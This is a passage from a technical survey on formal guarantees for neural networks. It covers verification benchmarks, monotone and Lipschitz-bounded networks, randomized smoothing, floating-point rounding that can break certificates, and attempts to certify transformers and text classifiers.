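| Generating images of a car at a set distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

When researchers first checked the collision-avoidance networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. Three tools now settle every instance within a time limit of about two minutes. The CIFAR-100 instances exclude images that a simple bound can verify, so the CIFAR-100 score understates what the tools can do on typical images.

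The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has only 18 instances, some of which change a single pixel. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of verification, which also depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much.

A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI system Claude Code. The organizers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that other software can check. Most verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) warn in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that rounding in the running program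 can invalidate their proofs.

### Verifying monotonicity

As mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues raise a monotonicity penalty until a proof succeeds. They use a mixed-integer solver for the proof. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope in an input is a sum over the active ReLUs. The function g from the first section,

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

has slope z₁ − z₂ in x₁, where each z is 1 if its ReLU is active and 0 if not. The solver looks for the lowest possible slope and finds −1, for example at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. If we allow only x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU can't be active without the first, so the lowest slope is 0 and g is monotone in x₁ there.

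The penalty's weight starts at 1 and grows tenfold after each failed proof. With 100 hidden neurons, a proof took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer, but Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 binary variables. They therefore split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and require each block to be monotone. This is stricter than necessary, because two blocks that each reverse the direction of change form a monotone network, even though neither would pass the check on its own.

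The resulting networks are more varied than a constraint on the signs of the weights would allow. In one of them, 43% of the paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights.

On a dataset of chest X-rays, the method was less accurate than a deep lattice network when both used fixed image features, with 62.3% against 65.4%. Its accuracy rose to 66.3% when Liu and colleagues also trained the part of their network that extracts the features, but the lattice network's result came without such training.

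Sivaraman and colleagues repair the predictions instead of the network. Suppose a network values a house at 300,000 with two rooms, 280,000 with three and 320,000 with four. For each house, their method returns the highest value the network gives to any otherwise identical house with the same number of rooms or fewer. The three-room prediction rises to 300,000 and the other two stay the same. Adding a room only adds houses to this comparison, so the repaired prediction, which they call the upper envelope, can never fall.

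This argument works for any network, so the envelope is monotone by construction. The solver is needed only to compute the envelope, but it has to run for every prediction. Each run took a few seconds on a dataset of cars' fuel consumption, while searching the whole input domain for the worst violation took 48 minutes. The search for one prediction is easier because one of the two inputs being compared is fixed, but it still slows down as the network grows.

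The envelopes reduced accuracy very little, if at all. On the fuel data, the mean squared error went from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on which features had to be monotone. On Boston house prices, the error fell slightly, from 14.37 to 14.19, with rooms as the monotone feature. Retraining the network on its counterexamples and then applying the envelope reduced the error further, to 11.54.

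Both methods date from 2020, and newer architectures have removed much of the reason to use them. Several designs in the earlier comparison table are slightly more accurate on COMPAS than Liu and colleagues' verified network and need no solver.

Researchers have continued to verify monotonicity mainly with general-purpose tools. Some networks in the competition estimate how many records a database query will return, and their outputs should grow with certain inputs. The aircraft-parts benchmark also includes monotonicity, but only near individual data points. Seven tools settled every instance in that benchmark.

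Monotonicity was awkward to state in the competition's old file format. It compares a network's outputs for two inputs, but a property in that format could refer to only one run of the network. A new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, lets a property refer to several runs, and the 2026 competition used it for a benchmark on the monotonicity of 31 collision-avoidance networks.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

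For robustness, verifiers usually check one image at a time and try to prove that no small change to it alters the predicted class. Bounds for an ordinary network are often too loose for this, so certified training includes the bounds in the loss. The simplest version passes intervals through the network at each training step and penalizes the network if the worst scores within those intervals could change the prediction. For our function f with x between 0.4 and 0.6, intervals give an output between 0.2 and 0.6, although the true range is 0.4 to 0.5. Certified training favours weights that keep this gap small.

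Interval bounds alone restrict the network heavily, so recent methods mix them with a loss computed on attacked images. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained in this way, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image:

| Data and largest change per colour value | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
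| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wide network for 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may be at least as robust. If all the timed-out images were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard network's 72.6%. A longer time limit might therefore reverse their order.

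These scores aren't directly comparable with those of 1-Lipschitz networks, which are usually certified for Euclidean distance. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.43. The best Lipschitz-bounded network in the earlier table certified 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.42. Its certificates also cover larger changes to a few pixels, which those behind the 66.0% in this table don't. For someone concerned only with tiny changes spread over the whole image, certified training gives guarantees for more images, but each certificate can take minutes instead of one pass through the network.

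### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets a certificate from any classifier using only its outputs. It classifies many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common class. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of image x is assigned class A, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value.

The function p is Lipschitz even if the original classifier isn't. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. The fraction of the new cloud that doesn't overlap the old one is at most r/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4r/σ. Since p can change only through that fraction, its Lipschitz constant is at most 0.4/σ. More noise makes p flatter, but also makes the images harder to classify.

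As in a 1-Lipschitz network, a known constant and a gap give a certified radius. If A gets 90% of the votes and σ = 0.5, p has to fall by 0.4 before another class can win, which takes a distance of at least 0.50. A sharper argument uses the exact shape of the Gaussian and gives

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. For this example, r = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

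Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample of votes and uses a lower limit that has a small probability, such as 0.1%, of being wrong. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and large radii require many samples. Suppose every sampled copy gets class A and σ = 0.5. With 100 copies, p is at least 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. With 1,000 copies the radius is 1.23, and with 100,000 it is 1.91, so a thousand times as much computation makes the radius about two and a half times as large.

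Smoothing has the advantage of working with the most accurate classifier available. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an image-generation model to remove the noise that smoothing adds before classifying each image, and certified about 54% of ImageNet test images at radius 1. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at this radius, but it needs only one evaluation per image and its certificates don't depend on random sampling.

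### The three routes side by side

| | By construction | Verification after training | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The property holds for all inputs | The proof covers a chosen region | The certificate covers a ball around one input, with a stated probability |
| Cost per network | Some extra computation in training | Seconds to hours for each property | Often training on noisy data |
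| Cost per input | Usually one evaluation | None if the proof covers the whole domain, otherwise up to the time limit | Hundreds to many thousands of evaluations |
| After retraining | The guarantee still holds | The developer needs a new proof | New votes give new certificates |
| Properties | Only those with a suitable architecture | Most that linear inequalities can express | Mainly stability under small changes |
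| Signs of failure | Low accuracy or small radii | A counterexample or a timeout | No clear majority or a small radius |

Verification is the most flexible of the three. For example, a collision-avoidance network may be required never to advise a left turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. No standard architecture guarantees this, but a verifier can check it. A counterexample also shows what went wrong, whereas a network built to be monotone in the wrong direction may just produce a flat output, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

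The two approaches can also be combined. A user could accept a 1-Lipschitz network's certificates where they are large enough and run a verifier only on the remaining images. Building one property into a network can also make a different property much easier to prove.

### Using monotonicity to prove safety

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* gives an example of this. The aim is to prove that a system, such as traffic on a motorway, never reaches an unsafe state. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is low for the starting states and high for the unsafe ones. If B can never cross a threshold between these low and high values as the system moves, the system is safe.

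Checking this normally means considering infinitely many states, but monotonicity reduces them to a few. Suppose a system with states between 0 and 10 moves from x to F(x) = x/2 + 1. It starts at 2 or below, and states of 8 or more are unsafe. Let B(x) = x, with a threshold of 5 and cells of width 2.

The cell from 4 to 6 contains some states below the threshold of 5. The highest state the system can reach from this cell is F(6) = 4, which is also below 5. Because F and B never decrease, this one evaluation covers every state in the cell. The lower cells pass in the same way, since F(2) = 2 and F(4) = 3. The cells from 6 upwards start above the threshold and need no check. The system therefore never crosses 5, so it never reaches 8.

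For larger systems, B is learned with a max-monotone network, the extended min-max network mentioned earlier. It passes each group's maximum through another monotone network and adds one group that uses the largest entry of x. These networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on a box.

The training loss adds up the violations at the corners of the cells. Checking this finite list of corners is enough, so a loss of exactly zero proves that there are no violations anywhere. The monotonicity penalties described earlier can't give a proof in this way, because they check only a sample of the infinitely many possible inputs.

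The method proved the safety of a traffic model with 1,000 states in about nine minutes, using 151,001 queries to a simulator. For a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators based on a power grid, it took 13 minutes and 13,666 queries. Two existing methods, one based on counterexamples and one on Lipschitz bounds, could solve a predator-prey model with two states but could not solve it with three states within 12 hours. The new method solved it with 100 states in 10 seconds.

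These results assume that the system is monotone, which the user must know from physics or the system's design because the method doesn't check it. They also assume that any state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe. This holds for traffic density but not for temperature, because a room can be too hot or too cold. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of states only if the number of cells stays fixed. Training may also never reach zero loss, in which case the system may still be safe but the method doesn't prove it.

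### Convexity doesn't make every question easy

A convex network is easy to minimize, so we might expect its Lipschitz constant to be easy to compute too. In general it isn't, even with a single hidden layer. Take the ICNN

h(x) = ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂).

The weights of h's three ReLUs form the vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−2, 1). Wherever h is linear, its gradient is the sum of the vectors of the active ReLUs. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum. The longest is (3, 1), the sum of the first two vectors, with length √10, about 3.16. Adding the third vector would give (1, 2), which is shorter.

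With n vectors there are 2ⁿ possible sums. If the network has d inputs, only about n^(d−1) of these sums can be the longest, and the best exact algorithms essentially try all of those candidates. For 100 ReLUs, that is about 10,000 sums with three inputs and about 10¹⁸ with ten.

Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no exact algorithm can do much better, because the power of n in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Euclidean distance, and Das and colleagues mention that an AI system independently found a proof. Researchers had posed the question in an equivalent geometric form by 2020.

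The answer depends on how we measure distance. With the 1-norm, which adds up the changes in all inputs, the constant is the largest entry in any possible sum. We can maximize each entry separately by taking only its positive weights or only its negative ones. For h, the first entry can reach 2 + 1 = 3 and the second 1 + 1 = 2, so the constant is 3. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this constant is easy to compute for deeper ICNNs too. If we instead measure distance by the largest change in any one input, the computation for d inputs takes 2ᵈ times a polynomial in the network's size, which is manageable for ten inputs but not for 100.

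The hardness result concerns exact constants, and good approximations are feasible when there are few inputs. A designer who needs a convex network with a known Euclidean bound can also limit the norms of its layers during training. The resulting bound may be higher than the true constant, but finding it doesn't require searching through the sums.

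## Does the guarantee hold in the program that runs?

The proofs in the previous sections assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and most operations round their result to fit. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Such errors can affect both the network's output and the program that computes its certificates.

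### Bounding the spectral norm from above

The certified radius is a gap between scores divided by a multiple of the Lipschitz constant, so underestimating the constant makes the radius too large. Power iteration approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below. In the earlier example of a matrix with stretches of 3 and 1, the first estimate was 2.24, and stopping there would make the radius 34% too large. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the method may never converge to that direction.

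*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses Gram iteration instead. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. For the example matrix, this is √10, or 3.16. Each round replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of M's. After one round, the stretches are 9 and 1 and the Frobenius norm is √82, whose square root gives an estimate of 3.009. Another round gives 3.00006. The estimate improves because each round makes the largest stretch dominate the others more. Wherever the program stops, the estimate is too high, never too low.

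The division that produces the radius also introduces rounding error. In one example from *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), the error was only in the 13th decimal place, but an exact guarantee allows no error. The paper proposes computing a lower and an upper limit for every number and reporting the lower limit of the radius.

### A certifier with a proof of its code

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proved that whenever the program certifies a prediction, every input within the stated distance gets the same predicted class. The program works with exact fractions and rounds square roots up.

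While building it, they found three faults in the reference implementation of GloRo, the training method with a "not certified" class:

- **Small weights.** To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length during power iteration. With small weights, this made the Lipschitz constant far too low.
- **Rounding.** In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed constant was exactly zero, so the code certified every input at every radius.
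- **Tied scores.** The code certified any prediction in which all classes had the same score, although such an input lies on a decision boundary.

To demonstrate the first fault, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This hardly changes what the network computes. GloRo's code then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

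The faults had little effect on networks that nobody had tampered with. The verified program certified 95.74% of predictions on an MNIST network trained with GloRo, and the original code certified 95.76%. The verified program took 19 hours to compute the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network, but then certified each prediction in about 8 milliseconds. The proof still assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

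### When the network itself rounds

A Lipschitz bound is usually too cautious, but its slack doesn't always absorb the network's rounding errors, as Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For all three networks certified by the Dafny program, a search near the decision boundary found pairs of inputs that disproved a certificate. Those certificates had tiny radii, at most about 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search around ordinary test images found no false certificates.

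Someone who controls the weights can create false certificates at the usual radii too. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect from the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.30 or to 0.33 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125 in both cases. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10.

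A larger Lipschitz constant doesn't solve this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead subtracts separate allowances for rounding. A prediction is certified at radius ε if, for every rival class,

computed gap − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the two scores. The exact gap at the image may be up to E₁ smaller than the computed one. Moving the input by up to ε reduces the exact gap by at most Lε, and rounding at the new input can reduce the computed gap by another E₂.

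The method finds E₁ and E₂ by tracking the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds a new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. An optional step also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measured difference to tighten the allowances.

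The table shows certified robust accuracy for 32-bit networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. ERAN is an existing verifier that accounts for rounding.

| Dataset | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 17.5% |
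| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% | – |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 0.7% |

The comparison favours ERAN, because Murray modified ERAN to count only part of the rounding error and ERAN's certificates cover a smaller set of changes. With its own 32-bit settings, ERAN certified almost nothing outside MNIST. It was also slower, taking 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre chip, while Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

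CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images are long vectors, about 207 times the radius, and rounding errors grow with that length. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture, but its inputs are only 35 times the radius. Precision matters even more than input length, since both tools kept all their certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but could certify nothing in 16-bit.

Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The Dafny program's code is proved correct, but only for a network that computes without rounding.

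### Rounding in monotone networks

Monotone networks can keep their guarantee exactly, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (Mikaitis, 2023) proves that sums and products computed under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, preserve order as long as the additions happen in a fixed sequence. ReLU involves no rounding, so a ReLU network with non-negative weights is also monotone in floating point if the program follows the standard and always adds in the same sequence.

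The order of addition matters because 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 is 16,777,216 when added from left to right, but 16,777,218 if the two ones are added first. If a program adds the numbers in a different order for each of two applicants, the better one could get a slightly lower score.

The matrix units in many AI chips don't follow the standard. They add several numbers at once and round only at the end. On an Nvidia A100, Mikaitis added eight ones to 33,554,430 and got 33,554,436. Starting from 33,554,432 instead gave 33,554,432, so raising one number by 2 lowered the sum by 4. The second starting value is a power of two, where the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles, so the unit discarded the ones before adding them. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports that such units, including those in the newer H100 and B200, generally don't follow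 the standard, and that results can differ between generations.

The activation function can cause the same problem. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is an S-shaped function that always rises in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, where SoftSign is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. At the larger input, the denominator rounds up, which makes the fraction too small.

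Rounding can also break the guarantee in designs that rely on cancellation. The added-slope network is flat where a falling network exactly offsets the rising term, but the program rounds the two separately, so their computed sum can decrease. The same can happen in a lattice with equal neighbouring values, because interpolation adds a rising term to a falling one.

These violations are usually tiny. If every computed output is within e of the exact one, a monotone network's output can fall by at most 2e when an input increases. The fall on the A100 was about one part in eight million. A fall this small could change a loan decision only for an applicant almost exactly at the threshold.

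### Convexity and quantization

Rounding almost always breaks exact convexity, because it turns a smooth slope into steps. For example, rounding x to the nearest whole number gives 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A convex function with those values could be at most 0.6 at x = 0.6, but the rounded value there is 1. If the rounding error is at most e, the convexity inequality fails by at most 2e, and the exact function's value at the input with the lowest computed output is within 2e of its true minimum. The steps matter more to a search that estimates slopes from tiny changes in the input. With e = 10⁻⁶ and a change of 10⁻⁶, the estimated slope could be wrong by 2.

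Quantization stores weights in far fewer bits, often 8 or less, to save memory and time. If zero is one of the allowed values, rounding a non-negative weight to the nearest allowed value can't make it negative, so the quantized weights still define a monotone or convex network, though perhaps a less accurate one. Rounding a lattice's stored values can't reverse their order either.

Rounding breaks limits on size more easily. A rotation by 45 degrees has entries of about ±0.707 and preserves every length. Rounding its entries to the nearest eighth makes them ±0.75, and the matrix then stretches every vector by a factor of 1.06. Twenty such layers stretch by a factor of 3.2, so a radius computed for L = 1 would be more than three times too large. The developer has to recompute the Lipschitz constant from the quantized weights.

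Quantization's effect on the output can also be bounded. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) replaces layers with quantized versions one at a time and adds up the resulting changes, each multiplied by the most the later layers can amplify it. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) proves a similar bound for the largest change in any one output. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the later layers don't amplify these errors, so the bound grows much more slowly with depth.

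*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) gives an example of a guarantee that fails suddenly. ("Monotone" here doesn't refer to the order of the inputs.) The networks repeat a calculation until it settles, and a condition on the weights guarantees that it will. In networks trained on MNIST, rounding the weights to five or more bits left the calculation stable, but rounding them to three or four bits made it diverge. Including the rounding in training restored the guarantee at four bits.

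### Before the data reach the network

The guarantee applies to the numbers that enter the network, which may differ from the data a user sees. Suppose a lender's score should rise with the age of an account, but the software supplies the year the account was opened. A later year means a younger account, so the guarantee now makes the score rise for newer accounts. Missing values can have a similar effect. If the input is years since the last missed payment and the software enters 0 for people who have never missed one, the network scores them as if they had missed one this year.

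Rescaling an input preserves convexity, but some other transformations do not. For example, a network that outputs its input unchanged is convex in that input, but if the input is the logarithm of a price, the output is a concave function of the price.

Rescaling the inputs changes the radius that a Lipschitz bound certifies. Image software often divides pixel values by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, distances become four times larger, so a certified radius of 0.5 at the network's input covers a change of 0.125 in the original pixels. Murray's radius for HIGGS is also in standardized units, not the units of the physical measurements.

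### What an assessor has to check

An assessor should start with the exported weights, since the training code may not have enforced the constraint at the last step. Clipping guarantees monotonicity only right after a reset, and TensorFlow Lattice's projection can leave small violations. The assessor can check signs or compare neighbouring lattice values in one pass through the file. For a Lipschitz bound, the assessor can recompute the norms with a method that can't underestimate them. Murray's version of Gram iteration, which tracks rounding errors, did this for the CIFAR-10 network in 20 seconds.

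An assessor should next establish which number format and chip the deployed system uses, and whether the order of additions is fixed. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier tested. An assessor who doesn't know where the weights came from should therefore be especially careful about differences between the test system and the deployed one.

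Ideally, a tool would prove the property for the actual code. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 small problems, including 1-Lipschitz networks translated into C. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the problems, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. For now, the practical substitute is to run the whole system on the deployed hardware, changing one raw input at a time and looking for violations. This can reveal errors such as a reversed column or a missing-value code, but it can't prove there are no others.

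None of these checks shows that the required property was the right one. People who know the application have to judge whether risk really rises with an input, or whether a radius covers the changes that will occur in use.

Official guidance also calls for separate evidence about the deployed program. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the EU aviation regulator EASA asks applicants to verify that converting and optimizing a trained model has not adversely altered its properties. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Under an approach like EASA's, a proof about the architecture could support claims about the trained model, but the developer would still have to show that the property holds in the onboard software.

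## Can transformers and language models be given such guarantees?

Researchers have built transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with a known Lipschitz bound. But so far the bound has been too large to certify anything unless the model loses much of its accuracy. With text, it also isn't clear what should count as a small change to a sentence.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

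A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its attention layers replace each token's list with a weighted average over all the tokens. In the simplest case, where each token is a single number, the output for token i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = e^(a xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ e^(a xᵢxₖ),

where a is a learned number. With longer lists, the product xᵢxⱼ becomes a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

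Attention multiplies its inputs by weights that depend on those inputs, whereas an affine layer's weights are fixed after training. With a = 1 and three tokens whose values are 0, 10 and −10, the first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. Raising the first token to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and its output rises to 5.8. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, raising the first from 0 to only 0.01 moves its output by about 58.

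*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this slope grows with the variance of the other tokens. The variance has no upper limit, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) counters that a real model has only finitely many possible inputs, so the constant is finite in practice. But Kim and colleagues had already noted that a finite constant can be too large to be useful. The constant also depends on text length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves a bound proportional to √n for n tokens within a fixed range. On real text, the paper reports growth closer to the fourth root of n. At that rate, a text 16 times longer would double the constant instead of quadrupling it.

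### Replacing the parts of a transformer

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that tokens far from xᵢ get little weight. In the example with 10 and −10, the two distant tokens now have weights below 10⁻⁴², and raising the first token to 0.1 gives an output of 0.1. The Lipschitz bound holds for token values of any size, but it grows with the length of the text.

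In a test on predicting the next character of English text, a standard transformer with eight layers had a loss of 1.017. A version with each attention layer scaled to a Lipschitz constant below 1 had a loss of 1.079 at the same depth, and needed 16 layers to reach 1.029. The constraint also had a benefit, since the standard transformer failed to train beyond ten layers at a fixed learning rate. But only the attention layers were constrained, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network was not controlled.

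Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, change the other parts as well:

| Part | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product attention | Its slope has no limit | Rescale the lists to a length of at most 1 before comparing them |
| Layer normalization, which divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation | The slope explodes as the standard deviation approaches zero | Only subtract the mean |
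| Residual layer, x + f(x) | The bound grows with every layer | Multiply f(x) by a small number, initially 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Random starting weights | Their norms may be large | Choose starting weights by their spectral norm |

Kim and colleagues do give a Lipschitz bound for layer normalization. The two papers are compatible because programs usually add a small constant to the variance before dividing, which keeps the slope finite. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, the slope can still reach about 316.

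LipsFormer networks reached 82.7% and 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57% for the largest LipNeXt, but Qi and colleagues were aiming for stable training rather than certificates. Their guarantee covers the network only at the start of training, and they didn't limit the weight matrices after that.

### Enforcing the bound throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limit the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also remove layer normalization, use weighted averages for the residual connections, and divide attention's dot products by the length of the query and key vectors instead of its square root. To bound the whole network, they calculate how large each layer's activations can become, because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on their size, and then combine the layers' constants.

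Networks trained with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known spectral norm, performed as well as those trained with the more common AdamW and had a lower Lipschitz bound.

A small transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though that baseline may have been poorly tuned. The results were much worse for networks with 145 million parameters trained to predict the next token of internet text:

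| Network | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, the output is guaranteed to change by at most 0.1 only if the input changes by at most 10⁻²⁶⁵. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit floating-point format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the bound provides no practical guarantee.

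The true constant is probably far smaller. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Smaller activations may help with training at low precision. The network also trained stably without layer normalization, whereas the same design without weight limits diverged. But a certificate needs a proven bound, and Newhouse and colleagues leave finding a tighter one to future work.

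### Newer designs

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, apply the idea behind convex potential layers to attention. Their layer subtracts a multiple of the weighted average instead of returning the average itself:

x − η Σⱼ Pⱼ Ayⱼ, with Pⱼ proportional to e^(x · Ayⱼ).

Here x is the token being updated, the yⱼ are the tokens in its context, and A is a learned matrix. The sum is the gradient of a convex function of x, so for a fixed context the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x if η is at most 2 divided by the largest value of ‖Ay‖².

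With A = 1 and context tokens of 0, 10 and −10, the limit on η is 2/100 = 0.02. At x = 0, the weighted average has a slope of 66.7, so the layer's slope is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7 = −0.33, well within the allowed range. This bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens. When the context changes instead of x, the Lipschitz constant is finite but can exceed 1.

Furuya and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can approximate any function that has one output and the same Lipschitz limits, but they haven't trained such a network. They also warn that η depends on the range of inputs each layer can receive, which is hard to estimate in a deep network. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves a bound for another form of attention, and this bound is also independent of the text's length.

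None of this work has yet produced a competitive certified transformer. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### Certificates for typing errors

For an image, we can require that the prediction stay stable when every pixel changes slightly. Text needs a different measure of change, because a letter can't change slightly and adding one changes the length of the input. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

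Their classifiers turn each character into a list of numbers, apply one convolution and add up the results over the whole text. An edit replaces, adds or removes one of these lists, so its effect is limited by the largest norm of any list and the largest distance between two lists. A convolution that covers ten characters spreads the change to at most ten positions, so adding up the norms of its ten weight matrices gives a bound for that layer. Dividing each layer by its bound makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz in edit distance. If the winning score is 2.7 higher than any other, no two edits can change the prediction.

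The table shows the results on four datasets. The fourth column gives the true robust accuracy, which a program found by trying every possible single edit.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Certified for one edit | Truly robust to one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 13.9% |
| Sentiment of short reviews (SST-2) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.2% | 1.8% |
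| Sentiment of long reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news, 50 texts only | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% |

Trying every edit took 29 seconds per news text, because one text can have over 85,000 variants, while computing the certificate took a hundredth of a second. Trying every combination of two edits was impractical.

The constraint makes even these simple classifiers much less accurate. On held-out short reviews, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy but no certificates, while the constrained versions reached 63% to 67%. Giving the same answer every time would score 55.7%.

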